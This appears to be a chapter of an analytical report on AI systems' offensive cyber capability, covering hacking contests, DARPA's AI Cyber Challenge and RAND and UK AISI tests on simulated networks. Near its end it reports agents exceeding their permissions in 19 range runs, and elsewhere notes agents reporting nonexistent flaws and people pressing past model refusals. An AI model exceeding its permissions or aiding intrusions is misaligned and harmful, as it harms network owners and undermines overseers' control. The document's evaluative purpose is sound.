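The researchers tested all 12 combinations of four scaffolds and the three models. The best, a commercial security agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 of the 17 challenges and scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. Claude Code with the same model solved 11 and would have come third.

The winning combination cost about $95 to run. The researchers say it took roughly four hours, about a fifth of the humans' time, but their average times for each category add up to nearly 15 hours over all 17 challenges. The four-hour figure may leave out much of the time the agent spent on challenges it failed.

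The second-place result was also the best of 12, selected afterwards. A team entering one agent would have had to choose the right combination of agent and model in advance, and the model mattered a great deal. With Haiku 3.5, a smaller and older Claude model, the same commercial agent solved only three challenges.

The agent's developers later had it retry the five challenges it had failed, while they watched its work and stepped in when it got stuck. In one, the agent had wasted its budget trying to open a program that needed a screen, which its machine did not have. A person told it to study the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested looking at more of the program. The agent then found the flag. Two extra solves raised its total to 5,700 points, which would have won the contest.

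The researchers call this "pair hacking" and consider it the most effective way of working. The example shows that a few well-chosen hints can help an agent solve a challenge it would otherwise fail. This doesn't mean the pair would have won during the competition, because the developers were working after it ended and knew which challenges needed help. They also knew their agent far better than an ordinary user would.

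### NeuroGrid

Hack The Box, which had hosted Palisade's two contests, ran a much larger comparison in November 2025. The 72-hour event, NeuroGrid, gave AI-assisted and human-only teams the same 36 challenges. People supervised the agents in the AI-assisted teams, so these teams were not autonomous entries. The figures below come from Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, a March 2026 briefing for heads of corporate security.

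| Measure | AI-assisted | Human-only |
|---|---|---|
| Teams registered | 156 | 1,337 |
| Teams that attempted a challenge | 120 | 958 |
| Teams that solved at least one | 87 | 441 |
| Share of challenges solved, among teams that solved any | 27% | 16% |
| Most challenges solved by one team | 32 | 36 |

Hack The Box's headline figure is that AI-assisted teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human-only teams. The company divided the AI-assisted solve rate by the human-only rate for each of the 36 challenges, then averaged the ratios. A challenge solved by 4% of AI-assisted teams and 1% of the others therefore counts as a fourfold advantage and carries as much weight as one that half the field solved. The 27% and 16% in the table give a ratio of only 1.7. Including the teams that tried but solved nothing raises it to roughly 2.7. AI-assisted teams did better by all three measures, but the size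 of their advantage depends heavily on the method.

The advantage of AI-assisted teams fell from 3.2 times across the field to 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. Hack The Box concludes that AI adds less to the best hackers' ability because they already have the skill. But part of the fall is arithmetic, because if strong human teams solve 60% of the challenges, even a perfect AI-assisted team can do only 1.67 times as well. The company also sorted teams by their final rank, which already included any help from AI, so a middling team that AI had lifted into the top 5% would be compared with much better hackers than its own members.

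The best human-only team solved every challenge, and the best AI-assisted team missed four, so in late 2025 the strongest people could still beat any AI-assisted team that entered. The result is weaker evidence about AI in general, because there were 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-assisted ones, and the best team in a larger group will usually be stronger.

Sources disagree about whether AI makes teams faster on average. Hack The Box says AI-assisted teams were 1.4 times as fast across all teams that solved challenges, and about four times as fast in the top 5%. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* also reports a large gain at the top, but says AI-assisted teams were marginally slower on average. Hack The Box used median times, so the two may differ because they used different kinds of average. The gain for the top teams is the safer finding because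 both sources report it.

Hack The Box sells security training, practice labs and contests, and claims more than 800 corporate customers. Its briefing urges companies to train staff in both security and the use of agents, training that Hack The Box can provide. The counts come from a scoreboard and are probably sound, but the advice based on them deserves more caution, especially where the company matches contest ranks to career stages and treats the whole field as representative of junior staff.

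### Agents among the top corporate teams

Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 54 teams registered agent accounts in the company's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a contest for business security teams. They included 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100. Help Net Security observed that the teams using agents were the ones that least needed help.

Agent accounts made up 2.7% of all accounts and earned 4.6% of the points. About half of them were inactive, so the other half earned all of those points. A person could presumably also ask a model for a solution and submit the flag from an ordinary account, in which case the 4.6% would understate AI's contribution. Hack The Box acknowledges that the link between agents and high rankings does not prove that agents caused the strong results.

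The median solve also came earlier each year: 26.1 hours into the contest in 2024, 16.3 hours in 2025 and 13.8 hours in 2026. Hack The Box treats AI as a leading cause, alongside better preparation and tools. Yet about four-fifths of the drop came between 2024 and 2025, before the most capable agents existed. The challenges and teams also changed, and it is impossible to separate these causes using the data.

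### The selection problem

When stronger teams choose AI more often, a raw comparison overstates the benefit of AI because it includes the teams' existing skill. The invented contest below has 100 teams. Each strong team would solve 20 challenges without AI, and each weaker team would solve five. AI adds exactly two solves for any team that uses it.

| | Strong teams | Weaker teams | Average solves |
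|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 15 teams, 22 solves each | 10 teams, 7 solves each | 16 |
| Without AI | 5 teams, 20 solves each | 70 teams, 5 solves each | 6 |

The averages differ by ten, five times the real effect. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that AI had nearly tripled a team's results. If mainly weak teams had used AI, the raw comparison would instead understate its value and could even make it look harmful.

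An experiment can solve this by assigning AI access at random. Researchers would first test everyone's skill without AI, then, within each skill level, randomly choose who may use it. The two groups would be alike on average, so the difference in their scores would measure uplift, and comparing that difference across skill levels would show who gained most. With few teams, researchers could instead give each team a fresh set of challenges and allow AI on a randomly chosen half. Either version would work best in person, where organisers can check that people follow the rules.

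None of the contests described here did this. The William & Mary study gave the assistant to every participant, so it had no comparison group. It explains why some people used AI better than others but cannot measure uplift.

### Human-led, autonomous and hybrid teams at CSAW

Self-selection also affects the 2025 CSAW contest for language models, which Xi and colleagues run at New York University. Its standard track gave teams of up to three people ten days to attempt 16 challenges. Each team could direct a model itself, build an agent that worked alone, or combine the two.

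| Way of working | Teams | Average solves (of 16) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People directing a model | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
| Autonomous agent | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
| Hybrid | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |

Hybrid teams did best, which fits the result of pair hacking. But the last two rows cover only five teams, and one human-led team solved eight challenges, more than either autonomous entry. A student who can build a working agent in ten days is also likely to be a better programmer, and perhaps a better hacker, than one who can't. Xi and colleagues make the same point and warn against attributing the higher scores to autonomy alone.

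The table also leaves out most of the teams that enrolled. Seventy-five enrolled, 38 took part, and the table includes only the 22 that solved at least one challenge with valid records. If many teams tried to build an agent and failed, the average for agents is too high.

The conversation records resemble those from William & Mary. Xi and colleagues had a language model sort 48 human-led conversations, and it classed 60% as dependent on the AI, meaning that the person mainly asked for answers or next steps. These conversations averaged fewer than two rounds, compared with about ten when people and models worked the problem out together. Human reviewers agreed with the labels in 12 of the 15 conversations they checked, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact share.

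### The invited agent at Codegate 2026

Codegate, an international contest in Seoul, invited an autonomous agent to its final in July 2026. The South Korean university KAIST and the Codegate Security Forum built the agent. It placed 18th in the general division and second in the junior division, which is for individuals under 19, according to *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승*, a ZDNet Korea report (Kim, 2026). The agent was not eligible for prizes.

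The agent ranked 18th of 21 entries in the general division. The other 20 had qualified for a final that attracts some of the world's best teams, so this was a low rank in a very strong field. In the junior division, the agent placed second, beating all but one of 20 young finalists, who were not beginners either.

In the 24-hour general contest, the agent was 18th an hour after the start and seventh by early afternoon, according to Kim's *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경* (2026). An official warned at the time that many teams were holding back flags for challenges they had solved. The agent's fall to 18th may therefore partly reflect other teams submitting flags late, as well as the fast start and later slowdown seen with Claude and GPT-5 in other contests.

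The subheading of a newspaper report by Yoo (2026), *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, says that a strategy of combining several AI models decided who won the Codegate final, although South Korean coverage presented it as a match between people and AI. If that is right, the agent lost to people who were also using AI, and the result supports the case for human-led AI at the top level. It provides no evidence about how the same teams would have done without AI.

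### Experts or beginners

Whether AI helps experts or beginners more depends partly on what counts as help. AI mostly saves time for a strong hacker who would have solved a challenge anyway, but it may let a weaker hacker solve one they couldn't have solved alone. This may be why reports on NeuroGrid seem to conflict. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) emphasizes experienced teams' gains, but Hack The Box's ratio of solve rates is larger for the whole field than for the top teams.

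The William & Mary results also suggest that people new to hacking do better when they have experience with AI. Of the players with little security knowledge but a lot of practice with AI, 64% reached middling or high scores, while 85% of those with neither solved one challenge or none. One player with no security background kept asking the assistant to explain unfamiliar ideas, used the answers to set it better tasks, and solved several challenges. The player said afterwards that the hardest part was not knowing what to ask.

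In late 2025, AI probably made experts faster and let some beginners do things they couldn't do before, but beginners who could not direct it gained little. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on small groups, self-reported skill and teams that chose their own tools.

Newer models have probably increased how much beginners gain relative to experts. An agent that plans its own steps and runs its own commands depends less on good instructions, which the weaker players at William & Mary could not provide. Yamog, the developer with no security training who reached fifth place in a 2026 contest, fits this expectation, though building coding agents is a skill most beginners lack. Experts have also gained from the same models, and nobody has repeated these comparisons with the strongest systems of late 2026. A beginner who can solve more puzzles may still be unable to carry out a real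 intrusion, so RAND's test of novices on realistic attacks is more relevant to that risk.

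## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and the publication of its systems

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025, its second contest for automated systems after the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. Teams built systems that used language models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, was a partner. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, seven of 42 entrants advanced from the August 2024 semifinal, and each received $2 million to improve its system. Team Atlanta won the final a year later, and all seven finalists had to publish their systems.

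### Finding, proving and repairing flaws

The organisers planted flaws in real projects, such as the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a study of the final, that using new flaws kept the answers out of the models' training data. The researchers include members of three finalist teams and of the company that ran the contest, so they had unusual access but also an interest in the contest's reputation.

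In some challenges a system searched a whole project. In others it received a recent change to the code and had to find what the change had broken. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out four ways to score:

| Submission | Most points | What earned them |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | 2 | An input that reliably makes the program crash |
| Patch | 6 | A code change that stops every known crash from a flaw and passes the program's tests |
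| Assessment | 1 | A correct verdict on whether a bug report describes a real flaw |
| Bundle | 7 | Correct links between a proof, a patch and a report; wrong links lost points |

The value of a proof, patch or assessment fell by up to half as the deadline approached. A system that immediately proved a flaw earned 2 points. If it also repaired the flaw and linked the two submissions in a bundle, it earned 12: 2 for the proof, 6 for the patch and 4 for the bundle. Only about a fifth of Team Atlanta's points came from proofs. The team 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for proofs but finished sixth, largely because it lost most of its patch points to a software bug.

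DARPA also multiplied each challenge score by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of a team's submissions that were accurate. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost none of its score, while one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. This penalty moved the security company Theori from second place to third and reduced its prize from $3 million to $1.5 million. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), a comparison written before the results, reports that Theori's system could submit up to two speculative patches for each one backed by a proof.

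DARPA cut off the teams' access to their systems when the scored round opened, and the systems then ran for about 143 hours without human help. They could reach the internet only to use approved models and fetch what they needed to build the software. The round was a stricter test of autonomy than Palisade's contests, where at least one team supervised its agent.

Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on models in the scored round. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final, or $50,000 per team, along with technical support. Microsoft supplied computing credits for the semifinal and expert advice. The donations introduced potential customers to the companies' products. About 94% of the finalists' model spending in the scored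 round went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Results and costs of the August 2025 final

The seven systems together found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43, but DARPA has published two sets of percentages for this result.

| Total planted flaws | Found | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 70, as announced on stage | 54 (77%) | 43 (61%) |
| 63, as corrected later | 54 (86%) | 43 (68%) |

DARPA's editor's note says only that the contest's administrator reviewed the total and settled on 63. The seven flaws dropped from the earlier total of 70 were probably in challenges that did not count towards the score. Slides by Carney, the programme manager, titled *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, gave totals for 53 challenges from 28 projects. Zhang and colleagues count 63 flaws in 48 scored challenges from 24 projects. Adding the five unscored challenges they list gives 53 challenges from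 28 projects, because one project appears in both groups. DARPA was still using the total of 70 in a podcast that September.

DARPA's corrected page also wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws "identified". The teams repaired 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 they found. These figures combine the work of seven systems, none of which found all 54 alone. Team Atlanta's system had 43 accepted proofs, but some may have been for flaws that nobody had planted.

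DARPA initially reported 18 unplanted flaws, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with patches for 12. Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, an account from the non-profit organisation that helped report the flaws to maintainers, puts the number at 27, all of which engineers reproduced. Not all 27 were security problems. The maintainers of one project, for example, warn users in its documentation to expect errors when the software processes documents, so they did not treat such errors as vulnerabilities.

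Teams submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes, down from two hours at the semifinal. This average excludes flaws that no team patched.

The cost of "about $152 per competition task" is harder to interpret. Carney's slides define it as the cost of one success, which could be a proof, a patch, an assessment or a bundle, so a single flaw could produce several successes. The teams spent $359,000 in total. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply roughly 430 correct submissions after removing duplicates, or about $830 each. DARPA has not shown its calculation, but it may have counted duplicates, since one system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw.

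DARPA compares the $152 with bug bounties, payments for reporting flaws that range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The comparison is too favourable to the systems because a bounty has to cover the researcher's work, while the $152 excludes the cost of developing the systems and having people check their results.

### Language models and older tools

The finalists combined language models with methods that security researchers had used for years, such as fuzzing and static analysis. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it fail. Static analysis looks for suspicious code without running the program.

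All seven systems used fuzzing to find flaws and models to write patches. Five also had models write inputs intended to trigger a particular flaw. The other two, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse, relied on fuzzing to prove that flaws existed and gave models a supporting role. At the other extreme, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain produced about 90% of its proofs through direct AI reasoning, according to an estimate Trail of Bits made from interviews before it had seen the code.

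| Team | Final score | Spent on models | Spent on computing | Patches judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $29,400 | $73,900 | 84% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $21,100 | $18,500 | 79% |
| Theori | 210.7 | $11,500 | $20,300 | 32% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $12,200 | $63,200 | 23% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $2,900 | $54,900 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $1,100 | $38,700 | 75% |
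| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $600 | $7,100 | 33% |

To estimate what the models added, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same challenges. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws: 30 of 40 in C programs, but only 4 of 23 in Java programs. The finalists' systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed. The researchers mainly credit language models, which most teams had worked on more than their other additions to fuzzing. Models were especially useful when a program accepted only complicated inputs or when a recent code change showed where to look.

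Higher-placed teams generally spent more on models, but this does not prove that models determined the ranking. Reliability mattered at least as much. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped gaining ground partway through, probably because the Wireshark challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main machine ran out of memory and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues think a system that reliably ran only simple methods could have finished in the top three.

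Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, credited its win to its mix of methods, saying in The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025) that "giving up on traditional tools is not the way to go." His team's results fit this view, but the other teams' breakdowns make it impossible to tell how much of the winning margin came from the mix. Trail of Bits came second without reasoning models, which suggests that good engineering could make up for a less capable model.

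### DARPA's decision to publish

DARPA required teams to agree to publish their systems before anyone knew how well the systems would work. Its *AIxCC Rules v5* (2024) made publication a condition of entering the final and accepting its prizes. Finalists had to release both their semifinal and final systems within two weeks of the final, under a licence that let others use and change the code. If a team did not, DARPA could publish the team's system.

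Stephen Winchell, DARPA's director, argued that finding and repairing flaws was slow and expensive and depended on too few people, while attackers were already using AI. He said free tools would give defenders an advantage. Carney had told AFCEA, a military technology association, that some critical projects depend on one unpaid person working in their spare time. DARPA also wanted to create new security companies, and *ATLANTIS (2025)*, Team Atlanta's paper on its system, notes that finalists would receive help with commercialisation.

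Shellphish, Team Atlanta, Theori and Trail of Bits released their systems on 8 August 2025, the day DARPA announced the results. The team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain had until 10 August to release its system, and the remaining two teams had until 24 August. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* now links to all seven systems, along with contest challenges and scoring software. Trail of Bits also adapted its system so that individuals could run it.

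Zhang and colleagues note that a system that can prove a flaw exists may also help someone exploit it. They add that attackers could misuse proofs of unplanted flaws before maintainers repaired them. To reduce the second risk, the organisers reported these flaws privately and withheld details until a fix was available or a standard 90-day period had passed.

The researchers answer the broader objection by pointing out that the systems repair flaws as well as find them. DARPA's rules did require teams to build systems that do both, but a proof that a flaw existed could score without a patch. More importantly, the rules bound only the contestants, and somebody who downloads a system can use the part that finds flaws without the part that repairs them. The emphasis on repair therefore makes publication more useful to defenders but does little to make it less useful to attackers.

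Patches also need more human checking than proofs that a bug exists. Software can confirm that an input crashes a program, but a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. In one contest challenge, a patch stopped an image program from crashing but made it produce the wrong colours at the edges. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that a manual review of 630 AI-generated patches found 20–40% to be wrong despite passing all automatic checks. Maintainers then have to accept a correct patch, and users have to install it.

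Defenders have one advantage because they can test a change before releasing it. Publication also helped attackers less because fuzzing tools that could find more than half of the planted flaws were already public, and because turning a crash into a working attack can take much more skill than causing the crash. The publication rule also did not cover commercial products, so the teams did not release the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models that their systems used. Those companies therefore kept some control, as with Veria Labs' published system.

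These limits are a better reason to publish the systems than the repair requirement is. But they depend on the tools and models available in 2025, so they would not automatically justify publishing a system that could turn its findings into complete attacks.

### What became of the systems in 2026

After the final, DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important software. By the end of this programme in March 2026, the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 commercial and open-source projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site. DARPA had awarded $830,000, an average of $10,000 per flaw.

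Teams also reported their own totals, some of which may overlap with those 83 flaws:

- FuzzingBrain, the project that grew out of All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, found 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers confirmed 43 and had fixed 36.
- Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects. Maintainers had fixed nine and were working on eight more.
- The team 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 in the Linux kernel and related components, and 10 in other software.

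These results show that the systems' abilities extended beyond planted flaws. They are weaker evidence that publication helped, because the original teams did the work and could have done it without publishing their systems. Outsiders had trouble running the released versions, many of which depended on the contest's infrastructure. Team Atlanta's researchers therefore built OSS-CRS, free software that lets people run and combine such systems on ordinary computers or in the cloud. In April 2026 it joined the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group that supports shared security tools.

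Operators of critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt the technology. Theori's Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some operators did not understand how the systems would fit their equipment, and others could not get permission to use them. Trail of Bits has had more success with medical devices, through a partnership with the US health department, but it built an entirely new system for that work.

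Cybersecurity Dive quotes Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, warning that such tools could also give attackers an advantage. The article describes no attack using the published systems, but this is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because the article is mainly about defenders and nobody can monitor private copies.

Newer models may also have made these systems less useful to attackers and maintainers. Even in August 2025, Claude Code correctly patched 33 of the 63 planted flaws when Zhang and colleagues gave it proofs and crash reports. The researchers expect stronger models, such as Claude Mythos Preview, to allow simpler systems that do more on their own. Attackers and maintainers with access to such a model would have less need for the software DARPA published.

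## Tests of realistic attacks by RAND and the UK AI Security Institute

A model that can solve hacking puzzles may still be unable to break into a company. In 2026, RAND, a non-profit research organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, published tests that came closer to a real intrusion. RAND first compared people with and without AI help, then gave the same challenges to an AI agent. AISI built simulated company networks and let models attack them. In late 2025 there was good evidence that contest scores overstated what AI could do in a real attack. By December 2026 it was much harder to argue that they did, although AISI's hardest test still had no security team trying to stop the model.

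### What a contest leaves out

A jeopardy CTF gives players a small target, a clear goal and no defenders. An intruder has to decide which of possibly thousands of machines are worth attacking, and a clumsy attempt may alert someone who can block that route. Attack-defence contests add defenders, but the players still know which services to attack.

Include Security describes two more differences between contests and paid penetration tests. A tester has to judge whether a finding is a real problem, which can depend on the client's business. For example, a page that anyone can open may look like a flaw when the owner meant it to be public. The tester also has to explain to the client how serious each problem is. These are good reasons for a company not to replace its testers with an agent. They apply less to crime, because an intruder doesn't have to write a report and finds out whether a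 flaw is real by using it.

### The same agents on puzzles and on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) tested how well contest scores predict performance on a real network. Ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for flaws in a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The professionals each received $2,000 and agreed to work at least ten hours. The researchers scored each flaw by how serious it was and how hard it was to find and exploit.

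The researchers' own scaffold, ARTEMIS, came second with 95.2 points in its better configuration. The winner, a professional who scored 111.4, had studied the network's public side before the test began.

With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the Cybench challenges and the older scaffold CyAgent solved 45.9%, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 scored 53.2 points and CyAgent only 19.4. CyAgent ended its run there in under two hours, while ARTEMIS could work for 16, of which the researchers counted the first ten, a difference that the Cybench challenges were too short to reveal.

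The agents also reported more nonexistent flaws than the professionals did. Two of the 11 findings from the better ARTEMIS configuration were wrong, as were five of the 11 from the other. Eight of the ten professionals made no such mistakes. University IT staff knew about the test and monitored the network for problems, so the results do not show whether an agent could have stayed hidden.

SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges* describes another test from the second half of 2025, by the security companies Irregular and Wiz. When the researchers gave three models one website at a time, all three solved the same nine of ten challenges. When the models had to search all the sites at once, they did worse, and each success cost about 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped from site to site and seldom followed a promising lead far enough.

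The companies also compared an agent with a human analyst on a real incident. The agent worked for an hour without finding the weakness, which the analyst found in about five minutes. This is only one case, and the models in both studies are more than a year old, but the studies support Include Security's point that an agent can be good at puzzles and much worse at deciding where to look.

### RAND's trial with 157 people

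AISI commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. About half of the 157 participants had access to AI. Random assignment avoids the selection problem in the contest data.

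Some participants were novices and others had technical experience, sometimes in security. They had eight hours to work on three attack chains, each a series of linked tasks that made up a complete attack. The tasks involved networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Participants used the AI models as chatbots, and the models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

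Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were generally not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them.

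A result like this does not show that AI made no difference. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 48% of 40 novices with AI completed the chain, compared with 30% of 40 novices without it. The difference would again be 18 points, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to +39, so a trial of that size could easily fail to confirm a large effect.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Half of the participants with AI met refusals because of its safeguards, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up requests. Someone using a model without safeguards might therefore have gained more.

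### Claude Code on the same challenges

RAND's second study, published a month after the first, reached a very different conclusion. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code with the publicly available Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, and the models cost less than $20 in total to use. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when programs stopped responding.

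The two studies are compatible because RAND had changed both the models and how they were used. People in the trial had to carry out a chatbot's suggestions themselves, while Claude Code worked as an agent. RAND's results cannot separate the effect of newer models from the effect of no longer relying on a person to carry out the suggestions. The William & Mary contest suggests that removing the person mattered a good deal, since agents there beat most of the human teams using the same models through a chat assistant.

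The trial estimated how much difference a chatbot made to people, while the second study recorded whether an agent could complete the challenges. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anybody who can install Claude Code could get the same results, although no novices took part in the second study. This is plausible, given how simple the instructions were, but a beginner might not recognise a frozen program or know what to do about it. A trial that gave agents to randomly chosen novices would test the inference directly.

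In one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that another model had already made on the same target, so at least one of the quick, cheap runs did not start from scratch. RAND treats this as a warning that agents may exploit the remains of an earlier break-in if nobody has fully cleaned up.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled people will very soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they cannot already. The evidence fits this fairly narrow claim. The challenges used vulnerable machines that nobody was defending, and the researchers say such tests are becoming too easy to be useful. They want future tests to include defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. Such tests would cost more, and the results would depend on how good the defenders were. Tests of attack alone also leave out any help that defenders get from AI.

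### From CTF tasks to cyber ranges

AISI had run into the same problem with its own CTF tasks. In tests it published in April 2026, GPT-5.5 solved an average of 71.4% of the hardest set and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to the South Korean news site Digital Today. GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to finish one reverse-engineering task that AISI thought might take an expert about 12 hours.

Success on separate tasks does not show that a model can combine them. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces a test based on whole attacks, notes that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to order those tasks or recover from their own mistakes. According to TechInformed, the International AI Safety Report 2026 similarly found that in real operations AI could help with many stages of an attack but could not reliably carry out a long one without people. Agents ran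 irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors.

A cyber range tests the whole sequence of an attack. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and its range Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5, from a second company, completed The Last Ones in three of ten. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took this as a sign that the progress was not limited to one family of models.

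These results already weakened the claim that agents could not sustain a long attack. But the models started with access to the network, and AISI had built a vulnerable path into each range for them to find. In that respect the ranges were like very long CTF challenges.

### Zero Energy

AISI published the results of a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, on 1 December 2026. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the range tests whether a model can find and use a route through a network where none was intentionally planted. The designers considered likely attacks in advance and had the security design reviewed.

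*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with SpecterOps, a security company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer before a model solved it.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time.

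According to AISI, the two successful models formed theories about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the result as a rapid advance since April, when Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones.

Several conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with either model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The error makes it harder to judge how secure the network was. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, its failure suggests that the error did not make the network easy to hack.

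Switching off the safeguards was reasonable for a capability test, because safeguards can fail and AISI wanted to know what the model could do without them. RAND's agent study is more informative about products that people can already buy.

### Twelve successes in twelve runs

A model that succeeds in all 12 runs could still fail in later ones. If its true success rate on this range is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 12 successes in a row is *p*¹². This chance is 5% when *p* is 0.05^(1/12), or about 0.78.

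A model that succeeds 78% of the time would win all 12 about once in 20 such tests, so 78% is the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. The true rate could well be higher. A model that succeeds 90% of the time would have a 28% chance of winning all 12.

The same approach gives lower limits for the other results:

| Range | Model | Successful runs | Lower limit for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
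| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 9% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 30% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 9% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 76% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 78% |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's 12th run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Excluding that run is fair if the fault really was unrelated to the model. Counting it as a failure would reduce the lower limit to 66%.

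These figures come from repeated attempts on one network. AISI would have to test GPT-6.2 Astra on many different networks to estimate what share of company networks it could break into. The difference between a 78% and a 100% success rate may not matter much to an attacker who can try again for a few hundred dollars, but it matters a great deal if a failed attempt alerts the target, which could not happen in Zero Energy.

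### What remains of the sceptical case

Include Security's article on the 2026 BSidesSF contest argued that the gap between automated CTFs and automated penetration testing was still large. Zero Energy answers the article's point about goals fairly well. AISI had not planned a solution, so the models had to find their own route. They still had one clear objective, whereas a penetration tester tries to find as many important flaws as possible, but an intruder may also need only one route.

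The range results also partly address the point about size, since a model that works for 15 hours on a simulated company network can clearly handle more than a 200-line program. A large company's real network is likely to be messier than a simulation that a team built in five months. It would probably contain old equipment and forgotten accounts, which could either help an attacker or waste the attacker's time. ARTEMIS had already handled 8,000 real machines in 2025, though it made more mistakes than most of the professionals.

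Include Security's other points still stand. Breaking into a range does not show that a model can recognise a false alarm, judge how much a flaw matters to a business or write a useful report. Clients also cannot assume that an agent will stay within agreed limits. In July 2026, UK AISI began a separate series of 122 range runs with seven models. It identified 19 events in which agents exceeded their permissions, two of them involving an OpenAI model. Such failures make agents risky for companies to use, but they would not deter a criminal.

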